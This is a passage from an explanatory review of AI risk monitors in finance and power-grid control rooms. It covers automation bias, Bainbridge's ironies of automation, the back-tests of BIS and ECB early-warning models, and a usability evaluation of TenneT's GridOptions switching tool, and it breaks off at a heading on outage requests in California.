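# AI risk monitors in finance, energy and infrastructure: how they are meant to work with human experts, how the pairing fails, and what would justify trusting it

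## What an AI risk monitor does and how people can misuse it

An AI risk monitor is an AI system that watches a bank, a market, a power grid or some other high-stakes system for signs of danger and reports to people who can act. An operator, trader or risk officer usually reads the output and decides what to do, so the person and the monitor should be judged together, as a human-machine team. Even a monitor that catches nearly every fault does little good if its user has stopped reading the alarms, while a mediocre one can help a good deal if it catches what its user tends to miss. Much of what researchers know about how people work with monitors comes from the automatic alarms that control rooms and trading desks had long before AI.

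### From a reading to an action

A power line, for example, heats up and sags when it carries too much current. If it then touches a tree or disconnects, its load shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may also overload. Managing this risk involves five steps: collecting data, detecting a problem, diagnosing it, recommending a remedy and acting.

Meters send power flows, voltages and switch positions to a control centre every few seconds. A program called a state estimator fits these readings to a model of the network and computes the most likely condition of the whole grid, including places that have no meter. A screen can look normal only because its readings are ten minutes old. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, lists questions for operators in its slides *Real-time Assessments* (2023) about how they identify stale data,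 how they tell a data fault from a model fault, and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator. Staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and of NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, have reviewed how control centres keep assessing the grid after they lose data or tools. NERC's standard *TOP-010-1(i)* requires transmission operators to have criteria for the quality of their real-time analysis and a way of indicating that quality.

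Detection means comparing the flow on each line with its limit and checking what would happen if something else failed. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 1,000 megawatts, carry 600 megawatts apiece. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry roughly 1,200, so the warning should come before either fails. The next step is to diagnose the cause of the high reading, which may be a power station that dropped out, a windy afternoon in the north, a neighbouring line under repair or a broken meter. The recommendation depends on the cause. It might be to lower output at one plant and raise it at another or, as a last resort, to cut off some customers. A person or an automated system then sends the command.

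*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to describe such a division of labour. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Detection and diagnosis both belong to analysis, but it helps to treat them separately because a monitor can be good at noticing that something is wrong and poor at working out why.

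In the model, designers choose a level of automation for each stage separately. The scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to look first at how a given level affects the person's workload, skill and situation awareness, which is their current grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next. Designers should then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

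At every step a monitor can replace a person, support one or check one. For the power line, that might look like this:

| Step | Replace | Support | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Meters transmit readings, so nobody reads dials | Software marks stale or implausible values | Software compares a hand-entered value with nearby meters |
| Detecting | An alarm sounds with nobody watching the screen | A display ranks the most heavily loaded lines | An alarm sounds if the operator has overlooked a rising load |
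| Diagnosing | A program names the cause | A program lists possible causes and the readings that favour each | A program highlights readings that do not fit the operator's explanation |
| Recommending | A program selects the remedy | A program offers several remedies with their predicted effects | A program simulates the operator's plan and warns if it would overload another line |
| Acting | A relay disconnects the line | A program prepares commands for the operator to send | An interlock blocks a dangerous switching command |

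Stages and levels work well as a description, but it is less clear whether they also predict how people will behave. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may fail to describe operators in complex real systems, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as at level 5. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, roughly levels 6 and 7. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight of an AI system into monitoring and intervening. According to the paper, monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority and skill to step in,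 and there must still be an intervention that can work at that point. A person overseeing a risk monitor has to watch both the grid and the monitor.

### Three kinds of monitor

Fixed alarm limits are the oldest kind of risk monitor. An engineer or risk manager picks a number, and an alarm sounds when a reading passes it, such as when a power line's load goes above 95% of its limit or a trader's position exceeds $50 million. These alarms are not AI, but AI monitors commonly work beside them and must improve on them to be worth having. Anyone can see why a fixed-limit alarm went off, which is a great advantage, but these alarms miss problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as ten readings that are each slightly under the limit but dangerous in combination.

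Developers train machine-learning detectors on past records, either to recognise patterns that came before earlier trouble or to pick out departures from normal behaviour. A detector typically produces a score, often with no explanation, and someone must choose the threshold at which the score becomes an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but sets off more false alarms. Accuracy can also decline as conditions move away from the training data, a problem that Gaube and colleagues list as model drift. For example, a detector trained on a grid's records from before thousands of rooftop solar panels were installed may flag an ordinary sunny day as abnormal.

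Language-model assistants use the technology behind chatbots. They take in alarms, logs and operating manuals, then give a probable explanation of the problem, suggest a remedy and answer follow-up questions, so they belong mainly to the diagnosing and recommending steps. A wrong explanation can read as smoothly as a right one, whereas a user who gets only a score knows how little it explains.

### Relying too much and too little

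Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, which set much of the vocabulary on this subject, called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". In plainer terms, overreliance is following a monitor when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. A grid operator overrelies on a monitor by rerouting power around a line that it has wrongly reported as overloaded. A trading desk underrelies on one if, after dismissing forty false warnings about a fund, it also dismisses a correct warning on the day the fund fails.

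Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information. For example, a trader may trust a dashboard that shows a position as hedged, despite an email from the broker saying that the hedge never went through. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two errors that result from this bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the monitor did not flag it, as when an operator does nothing about an overheating transformer because no alarm has sounded, even though the display shows its temperature. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a risk officer sells a sound bond because the monitor has confused its issuer with another company. Automation bias can occur without AI or time pressure. The paper gives the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led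 to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. People who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

Complacency means checking a monitor less than its real reliability warrants. A shift supervisor who used to compare the monitor with the raw readings every hour, but stopped after a quiet year, has probably become complacent. This need not be laziness. According to a research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers differ slightly in how they distinguish complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to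 incorrect advice and treat missing advice as the test of complacency, whereas Kahn and colleagues classify both errors as automation bias.

Complacency is a habit of checking the monitor too little, overreliance is the outcome of acting on its mistakes, and neither proves the other. Someone who spot-checks an excellent monitor once a day may be using their time sensibly and will still occasionally follow a wrong output. Calling that person complacent would require knowing how reliable the monitor is, which often nobody has measured.

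Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause underreliance, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Underreliance has other causes too. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving the operator's role as a by-product of the automation.

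### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had worked out the consequences of that by-product role fourteen years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks of operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, along with two new duties: watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

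Taking over requires abilities that fade without use. A formerly expert operator loses the fine timing of manual control and may make the process oscillate. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. They need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than on an average day.

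Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens, as Bainbridge argues, citing vigilance research from 1950. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that operators must judge when to overrule a computer that was installed because human judgement is not good enough, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

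Bainbridge was writing about automatic controllers, so the argument applies only partly to the many AI risk monitors that just give advice. A grid operator who still switches lines every day stays familiar with how the grid behaves. But the operator is likely to get worse at spotting and diagnosing trouble unaided, because the monitor takes over that work, and the same skill is needed to catch the monitor's mistakes. Bainbridge also argued that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent".

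The paper suggests modest remedies. Operators could take manual control for a short period each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually. Frequent alarms have the benefit of keeping people in practice. The final irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

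Bainbridge supports all this with argument and a handful of earlier studies, not an experiment of her own, but the argument has lasted. The design standard in *Automation*, from the US aviation regulator (FAA), requires an active role for users at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system passively. Three decades after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persist.

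### Why the expert stays

People are badly suited to this job, and engineers do remove them from it when a process can fail within seconds, where Bainbridge accepted that only a reliable automatic response will work. Removing them is harder to justify for slower dangers such as financial crises and large blackouts. These are rare, so a monitor has few past cases to learn from and its owners have few to test it on. The next one may also have a cause that appears nowhere in the records. As Bainbridge pointed out, written procedures can't cover every event either, and plants train operators to follow instructions but count on them to handle what the instructions leave out.

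Cutting power to a town or freezing a bank's trading over a false alarm does real damage, and an expert can often find out things the monitor can't, for instance by phoning the substation. Software also can't answer for the decision, since a company cannot discipline it or call it to testify. Bainbridge expected that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

That last reason can do harm if it is the only one. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, which creates only an illusion of human control. They distinguish three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it.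 In synergy, the person steps in when the AI is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

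## Finance: proposed monitors and their tests on past data

Banks already use software to screen individual payments for fraud and money laundering, but central banks and supervisors want to be warned when a whole market or the financial system is heading for trouble. They usually divide this risk into vulnerabilities and triggers. A vulnerability is a weakness that can persist for years, such as heavy borrowing by hedge funds. A trigger is an event that exposes it, such as a war or a bank failure. Economists have decent statistical measures of vulnerabilities, but central bank staff still judge triggers mostly by reading and discussion.

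Severe financial stress is hard to forecast because it is rare and spreads differently each time. In *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets*, a speech to central bankers in Mexico City, Gelos (2025) said a forecasting tool should warn well ahead without raising many false alarms. It would be even more useful if it showed where the trouble was coming from. Machine learning might help because it can process hundreds of data series and find relationships that simple equations miss, but earlier results conflict. Gelos's slides list a 2019 study in which such models performed poorly on banking crises, and two 2020 studies with better results for financial crises defined more broadly.

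### The BIS early-warning monitor

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built around one small anomaly in currency trading. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, published the paper.

A trader can change euros into yen directly or go through dollars. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen, the route through dollars gives 165 yen. If the direct rate is 165.02, there is a gap of 0.02 yen, and anyone who buys on the cheap route and sells on the other makes a profit. Traders normally close such gaps within seconds. When the gaps persist, something is stopping them, and in the past that has tended to happen when markets more broadly were under strain. In symbols, with S for an exchange rate:

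gap = S(euro–yen) − S(euro–dollar) × S(dollar–yen)

The researchers calculate the gap every minute and take its standard deviation over the day, because positive and negative gaps would cancel out in a simple average. They average the daily figures over 20 trading days. The monitor predicts this 20-day average for a window that starts 60 business days later, so a forecast made in early July is for October.

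The model's inputs are 125 daily series. They include the same kind of gap for other currency pairs, measures of expected volatility, spreads between buying and selling prices, share indices, government bond yields and forward exchange rates. They also include risk reversals, which show how much more traders pay to insure against a currency moving one way than the other. The model also gets calendar markers, because trading conditions often change around the end of a quarter.

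The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes the data day by day and carries a memory forward. Its gates produce numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new data to add. One part of the network gives each of the 125 series a weight for the day. The weights add up to one, so one series can get more weight only if others get less. The network then divides all the weights by the largest and multiplies each series by the result, which leaves the series with the largest weight unchanged and scales down the others. A second part of the network turns the scaled series into a forecast.

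A supervisor can look at these weights, which is the main attraction of the design. They show which inputs the forecast depends on, but not why. If the weight on Swiss franc options jumps, the analyst learns that the forecast now relies more on those prices, but still has to work out what is happening to the franc.

The analyst then gives the language model a prompt that names the series with the highest weights, along with a batch of recent news. In a demonstration, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 articles from the first half of July 2023. They told it that the monitor had flagged dollar–franc risk reversals, forward rates for the Australian dollar and the parity gaps of two other currency pairs. They asked it for exactly three developments that a supervisor should watch, in order of importance, using only the attached articles.

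The analyst receives a forecast, a ranking of the data series behind it and a note with three bullet points. These cover detection and the start of diagnosis, while people do all the recommending and acting. In November 2025 Gelos described the news search as a proof of concept that staff still carried out by hand.

### How the BIS monitor did on past data

The researchers trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the following three and a half years. They compared it with an autoregressive model, which forecasts the gap using only its past values. Even with 500 days of history, this model mostly predicted that the gap would be the same three months later.

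The network did worse than that rule. In predicting a measure that averaged about 0.009 in the test years, its average error was larger by 0.0007. The difference was the same on ten dates of known market stress, when a warning would have mattered most. Both differences were statistically significant. The gap equals 39% of the measure's standard deviation, which is a large shortfall against a rule that needs no neural network, although Aquilina and colleagues call it small.

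The researchers put more weight on a different test, which asks whether the forecasts rise and fall with the later outcomes, and the network did better on it. Its forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in the outcomes. When the researchers added the simple model's forecasts to the regression, the network's forecasts still carried information, while the simple model's added nothing significant. The network therefore seems to pick up something about direction, but the levels of its forecasts are unreliable. When the forecast rose by one unit, the outcome rose by only about half a unit, and there was also a constant bias. A supervisor could correct for both, but only by using the outcomes, which aren't known when the forecast is made. The regression also rests on just 43 data points.

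The strongest evidence for the monitor comes from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed on the 10th and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse later in the month. The network's forecasts for that period, made around December 2022, had risen, even though its training had ended two years earlier and none of its inputs related directly to banks. The weights on a measure of euro liquidity and on the parity gap between the euro and the Swiss franc also rose before the takeover. This is suggestive, but the December data already included that autumn's crisis among British pension funds, so the forecast may partly reflect the aftermath of that shock rather than the approach of the next. The weights are weaker evidence than the forecast because they also moved when no stress followed, and with ten series, one will often be moving when something happens.

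The network did not forecast the market stress at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, although that period was part of its training data. The stress had a cause outside finance that did not show in market prices.

In a later policy brief, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues argue that the network's forecasts are smoother than the simple model's and should therefore produce fewer false alarms and less "warning fatigue". That is plausible, but a smooth forecast can still be wrong, and the tests do not measure false alarms. They set no level at which a forecast becomes an alarm, so they give no miss rate (the share of real dangers that go undetected) or false-alarm rate (the share of safe moments at which an alarm sounds).

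Results from another BIS model suggest that machine learning can sometimes beat the simple rule. Gelos described a random forest that Iñaki Aldasoro and other BIS economists built to forecast extreme market conditions up to 12 months ahead. The model averages the predictions of many decision trees. It beat an autoregressive model at every horizon for currency and money markets, but did less well in the US government bond market, particularly at long horizons.

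The trial of the news search produced a promising result, but it cannot count as a test on events the model had never seen. Gemini's top item for July 2023 was diverging views on US Federal Reserve policy, and in October a sharp rise in US government bond yields, the "Treasury tantrum", unsettled markets. The researchers chose Gemini because they believed its training data ended in early 2023. However, Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, more than a year after the tantrum. The instruction to use only the attached articles may have helped, but it does not rule out that the model used later knowledge. Disagreement about the Federal Reserve was also a fairly safe item to list in 2023, so the result would need to be compared with what the model lists when no market turmoil follows.

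A second, simpler trial concerned 5 August 2024, when markets fell sharply as investors abandoned trades financed with cheap yen loans. A language model read 200 to 300 articles from each of the two business days before the fall, without guidance from the network, and picked three items a day. For 1 August, its second item correctly explained that a stronger yen could force investors out of these trades. For Friday 2 August, none of the three items mentioned the yen, so an analyst who read only that day's note would have missed the warning. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a formal test, which seems right.

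### SPOT, an index of worrying news

In *A SPOT in the dark*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in July 2026, Kellner, Lang and colleagues address triggers directly. They built an index called SPOT, for "severity and probability of triggers", by having a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read about 1.07 million *Financial Times* articles from January 2005 onwards.

The model works through three prompts. With the first it discards articles that are not mainly about the economy or finance, which leaves about 654,000. The second asks whether an article points to an event that could severely damage the euro area's economy or financial system within a year, and about 146,000 articles pass. With the third, the model grades the event's probability and severity from 0 to 3 each, and records its likely timing and its source, such as financial markets, geopolitics or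 government budgets. SPOT is the average of probability times severity over all the economic articles in a month, where articles without a trigger count as zero:

SPOT = (1/N) × Σ (probability × severity)

Suppose a month has 100 economic articles, and 25 of them get a 2 on both scales. The index is then 25 × 4 / 100 = 1, which is close to its average since 2005. Its quarterly values have ranged from about 0.4 to 2.2.

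The index peaked around the start of the global financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The paper describes it as rising ahead of such events, but a peak at the onset gives little warning, and the standard version is a three-month average, which delays the signal further. Weekly versions rose earlier in several of these episodes but were noisier.

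The formal test uses a growth-at-risk model, which estimates how bad economic growth could plausibly get. Here it estimates a floor that growth should fall below only one time in ten. The model's penalty is 0.9 points for each percentage point by which growth falls below the floor and 0.1 for each point above it. The baseline model uses current growth and an established index of financial vulnerabilities. Adding SPOT indicators reduced the penalty by more than 6% for forecasts a quarter ahead and more than 10% for forecasts a year ahead, a larger improvement than the standard indices of financial stress, geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty gave. The gain grew by around two percentage points when the model gave triggers more weight at times of high vulnerability, which fits the idea that a shock does most harm to an already weak system.

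That is decent evidence that the news contains information about bad outcomes. It is weaker evidence of an ability to warn, because the comparison tests the models on the same years, 2005 to early 2024, that the researchers used to estimate them. The researchers also gave most of the pandemic quarters their own adjustment terms, so those quarters have little effect on SPOT's measured performance. Kellner and colleagues also point out that the sample contains two crises that came from financial markets, which probably favours financial indicators.

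The level of the index depends on the choice of language model. When the researchers gave the same sample of articles to four models, GPT-4o-mini found triggers in 24.2% of them, GPT-4.1-nano in 13.4%, GPT-5-mini in 10.8% and GPT-4o in 7.8%. The larger models mostly flagged a subset of what GPT-4o-mini had flagged. After rescaling, the indices from the other models still rose and fell much like the original, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88. But a central bank that set an alarm at, say, 1.5 would have to choose a new threshold whenever it changed the model.

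### Reading the central bank's own reports

The ECB has also used language models to analyse its own writing. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of measuring the tone of the 43 *Financial Stability Reviews* that the bank published between 2004 and 2025. The oldest method counts words from a list of 96 positive and 295 negative terms. It is transparent and always gives the same answer, but it can't distinguish "the contraction is deepening" from "the contraction is easing". The second uses FinBERT, a smaller language model trained on financial news, to classify whole sentences. The third uses a GPT model to pick out the sentences that make a judgement about risk, about half of the total, and then to classify the risk in each as rising or falling.

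The three scores moved together, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84. The GPT score had sharper peaks in crises and showed more risk in the run-up to 2008 than the other two. Fell and colleagues do not claim that this makes it more accurate, because they had no correct answers to check it against. Unlike a word list, the GPT score may also reflect hindsight, since a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may rate a cautious sentence from 2006 as riskier than a reader would have at the time.

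This tool is proposed as a check on the experts' writing rather than a monitor of markets. A dashboard could compare each draft chapter with the risk rankings that staff have agreed, and flag a chapter that has become more alarming or more relaxed without any change in the analysis. Fell and colleagues say that such tools can "complement − but not replace" expert judgement. That role is easy to accept for checking drafts, because an editor can reread a flagged paragraph in a minute and decide whether the flag is justified, whereas a supervisor cannot check a forecast of market stress so quickly.

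### What back-tests can and cannot show

A back-test runs a monitor on past data to see whether it would have given warning. It takes few resources and can rule out bad monitors, though passing is less informative than failing. If a model cannot beat a forecast of "same as today" on old data, its owners should want a good reason to expect better on new data.

One problem with the BIS test is that its ten stress dates fall into only six separate episodes, because several are within a few weeks of each other. Even a perfect score on six episodes would leave a lot of doubt about a monitor, because one that catches just 61% of crises in the long run would still catch all six about one time in twenty. How often a monitor raises false alarms matters as much, and a later section works through the arithmetic of false alarms when the danger is rare.

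Markets also change, so these monitors are prone to model drift. The daily euro–yen measure averaged 0.014 in the BIS training data and 0.009 in the test years, while a widely used index of bond market volatility rose from 81 to 101. Researchers can also compromise the test unintentionally. Aquilina and colleagues note that finding a good network means trying many configurations, and if researchers choose one by its results in the test years, those years are no longer a fair test.

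Language models make this worse, because their training data may include accounts of the crisis they are supposed to predict. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists such data leakage among the pitfalls that the literature often understates. Telling a model to ignore such information, as the SPOT prompts do, does not guarantee that it will. Kellner and colleagues therefore compared labels from GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, with labels from GPT-5-mini, whose training data ends later. Only the newer model could have had hindsight about the months in between, so if hindsight affected the labels, the two should have disagreed more in those months. They agreed on 83.5% of articles before the first cutoff, 82.5% between the cutoffs and 82.9% after the second. This is reassuring, but most of the articles are harmless,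 so these figures could hide a shift in the few that matter. SPOT also jumped in spring 2026 with the war in the Middle East, which could not have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data. This shows the index working on new events, but newspapers were already reporting the war by then.

Warnings can change what happens next, too. If a supervisor sees a forecast of stress and asks banks to hold more cash, the stress may never come, and the record will then show a false alarm. Fell and colleagues mention preventive action as one reason a stability report can look wrong afterwards. A central bank's tone also influences how markets see risk, so an alarming statement might start the rush it was meant to prevent. Tests on past data miss both effects because nobody at the time saw the monitor's output.

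For the same reason, a back-test has no human user. All the scores above are for a model working alone, and they don't show whether a supervisor would have believed the forecast for March 2023 or what they would have done about it. Running a monitor in shadow mode, on live data while nobody acts on the output, removes the problem of hindsight but still leaves out the human user. It is also slow when crises come years apart.

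### Can people keep up?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, doubt that human supervision can work once AI runs much of the trading. They write that "human experts cannot effectively oversee AI that is operating at machine speeds" and that competition will reward firms that remove people from their decisions.

Their argument starts with what a bank does when a shock hits. It can stay, by holding its assets or even buying what others are selling in panic, or it can run, by selling and withdrawing its money. If a crisis is coming, the first to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt, so every bank watches the others. AI systems would make this choice much faster. They would also tend to choose alike, because they learn from similar data, pursue profit and come from a few suppliers. Markets look calmer than before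 when they all stay, but if they all run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

A central bank whose officials have to meet before they act will therefore respond too late. Worse, the banks' AI systems would factor in this delay and pull out in cases where they might otherwise have stayed, so keeping a human in the loop could make crises more likely. To avoid this, Danielsson and Uthemann propose lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators cross preset levels, with collateral rules agreed beforehand to protect the central bank and limit reckless borrowing.

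They don't think better monitors would solve the problem. Authorities fix the causes of the last crisis, so the next one tends to start somewhere nobody is monitoring, and the data that would reveal it arrive too late. Before 2008, authorities had not collected the necessary data, and the law kept them from combining much of the data that existed. Meanwhile, people would come to trust an AI monitor on routine tasks and then give it harder ones, until they relied on it most in the situations where it was least reliable.

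Aquilina and colleagues at the BIS respond to the point about speed by proposing to start earlier. They argue that three months' notice gives supervisors time to investigate, talk to market participants and prepare contingency plans. People then don't have to supervise the monitor at the speed it computes, which may be milliseconds.

The cases give this reply only partial support. In March 2023 there was time, if the forecast counts as a real warning. But a supervisor in December 2022 would have learned only that euro–yen pricing might become erratic in the spring, which does not point to a bank in California. In August 2024 the useful warning came two business days ahead and was gone from the list a day later. That might be enough time to call a few large banks, but not to reduce the borrowing that made the yen trades dangerous. With the pandemic there was no warning, so there was no extra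 time. The pandemic case fits the claim that monitors fail on new kinds of crisis, though the speed of AI trading had nothing to do with it.

The evidence for the objection is thin as well. Flash crashes, in which trading algorithms send prices plunging, show that machines can act too fast for people to keep up in a single market. But Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction of a system-wide crisis lasting minutes or hours rests on reasoning about incentives, not on past cases.

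Much of the disagreement goes away once surveillance and emergency response are treated as separate jobs. When a monitor looks for weaknesses that build up over months, an expert has time to question its output. Stopping a run that lasts an hour requires an automatic mechanism, much as Bainbridge accepted for industrial processes that can fail in seconds. People still have to decide in advance which indicators open the lending facility and at what level. If the trigger is too sensitive, a false alarm will release public money. Such triggers are hard to set for the same reason that monitors are hard to test, which is that there have been few past crises.

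It is harder to tell how much authorities rely on these tools in practice. In November 2025, Gelos spoke of research that supervisors could use. In May 2026, Fell and colleagues presented the drafting dashboard as something a central bank might use, and two months later Kellner and colleagues called their approach promising. None of the three describes an authority that changed a decision because one of these monitors raised a warning.

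## Power grids and other infrastructure: proposed monitors and pilots

Grid operators deal with trouble far more often than financial supervisors do. Lines overload, equipment fails and storms hit throughout the year, and an operator usually learns within minutes whether a remedy worked. Developers of control-room monitors therefore have many more cases of ordinary trouble to learn from and test on, though large blackouts are still rare.

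### What a grid operator does

Two systems do most of the monitoring today. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings and sends commands, while an energy management system runs the state estimator and tests what would happen if one line or generator failed. Engineers call a grid N−1 secure if it can lose any one of its N parts without an overload. Checking this for a grid with 2,000 parts takes 2,000 tests. Testing every pair of failures (N−2) would take almost two million, so operators have to choose the pairs that matter.

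If the grid fails a test, the operator can shift output between power stations, postpone some maintenance, or change the switches in a substation to reroute power. Switching is often the cheapest option, but a large grid has too many switch combinations to check by hand.

In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki uses a 1993 model by the psychologist Gary Klein to describe how operators make decisions. In this model, experts recognise a situation as similar to one they have seen, recall what worked then and check it before acting, which in a control room means running a simulation. They seldom compare a long list of options. Kroposki thinks operators most need help in emergencies, when alarms can come in at 1,000 an hour and leave them little time to recognise the situation.

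Grid operators' work is also getting harder. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) count 1,926 pages of NERC standards, which operators must use on top of regional and company manuals. The report also shows that top-level energy emergency alerts, which mean that an area is actually short of power, rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023.

A NERC white paper on AI in control rooms, published in November 2024, describes a "contract" between person and machine and leaves the final say to the operator. The idea of a contract is helpful because somebody then has to write down what the machine is supposed to catch. Without that record, an operator can't tell whether a silent monitor has checked a line and found nothing wrong or never checks for that kind of fault.

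Since then, grid companies have become more specific about what they want from AI, and a few have put tools in front of their staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists uses in both operations and planning, including recommendations to operators at critical moments. The main projects have reached very different stages:

| Tool | What the AI does | Stage |
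|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (TenneT, a Dutch and German grid company) | Proposes switching plans to relieve overloaded lines | In use in the control room |
| Genie (California's grid operator) | Checks requests to take equipment out of service | Pilot in 2025; in live use by 2026, according to its supplier |
| SEA-IT (a US national laboratory) | Sorts and explains alarms | Dashboard, presented in 2026 |
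| eGridGPT (the same laboratory) | Suggests remedies and tests them in simulation | Prototype, tested on a data-matching task |
| AI4REALNET (a European research project) | Advises on power grids, railways and air traffic | Research software, with releases planned until 2027 |

### Switching plans at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool checks for line overloads, known as congestion, up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to reconfigure substations to prevent them.

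The tool uses quality-diversity optimisation, which produces a collection of good plans that differ from each other, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the plan with the best score. One plan might remove an overload completely with five switching actions, while another removes most of it with two. The operator sees the evidence for and against each plan, chooses one and gives the switching instructions by telephone.

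Operators begin with a table that shows the coming day if nobody intervenes. They find the congested hours, then open a more detailed table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much. After that, they add the tool's plans and compare them. This order seems sensible because operators have to understand the problem before they see a solution, which keeps them in some practice at diagnosis.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Two of the five researchers worked at TenneT. Each operator did 11 small tasks in the control room while the researchers noted whether the operator managed alone, needed help or failed. Nobody failed, and four operators needed no help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end,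 and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100.

Three of the eight then did some freer tasks and rated the tool. On average they gave it 92 out of 100 for usability and 0 for workload, meaning no effort at all. However, the researchers had picked two of the three because they did so well on the earlier tasks, so the ratings are little guide to how the operators who struggled would find it. A workload of exactly zero also suggests that the tasks were too easy to strain the operators. All eight answered a questionnaire about trust, and their average score was a more cautious 69. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

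The evaluation shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they make better decisions with it, because it did not compare them with operators working without the tool. As Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks also never included a poor recommendation, so the evaluation could not test whether operators would follow one. They write that offering several options reduces both overreliance and underreliance, but this is their rationale for the design, and they did not measure it. Choosing among four plans also doesn't help much if all four depend on the same wrong weather forecast.

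GridOptions gives operators advice but takes no input from them in return. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a version that operators could steer. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators explained their reasoning aloud. Their reasoning depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time but the weather forecasts may disagree, while in real time the problem is clear but they may have only minutes to solve it.

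The operator would therefore use the proposed tool differently depending on how much time is available. After a sudden failure, they would limit the search to one region and less than five minutes. For trouble expected later in the day, they might notice that most of the good plans set one substation the same way. They would then keep that setting and run a new search to deal with the remaining overload, building the plan step by step. When planning for the next day, they would request plans for two conflicting forecasts and have the tool test each plan against the other forecast.

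This would partly answer Bainbridge's complaint that people who follow advice get no practice in thinking, since an operator who sets the constraints has to think about the grid. It might also take longer, and it gives a hurried operator more ways to ask the wrong question. Koster and colleagues have produced interaction patterns and a mock-up of the screen but have not yet tested them with operators.

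### Outage requests in California

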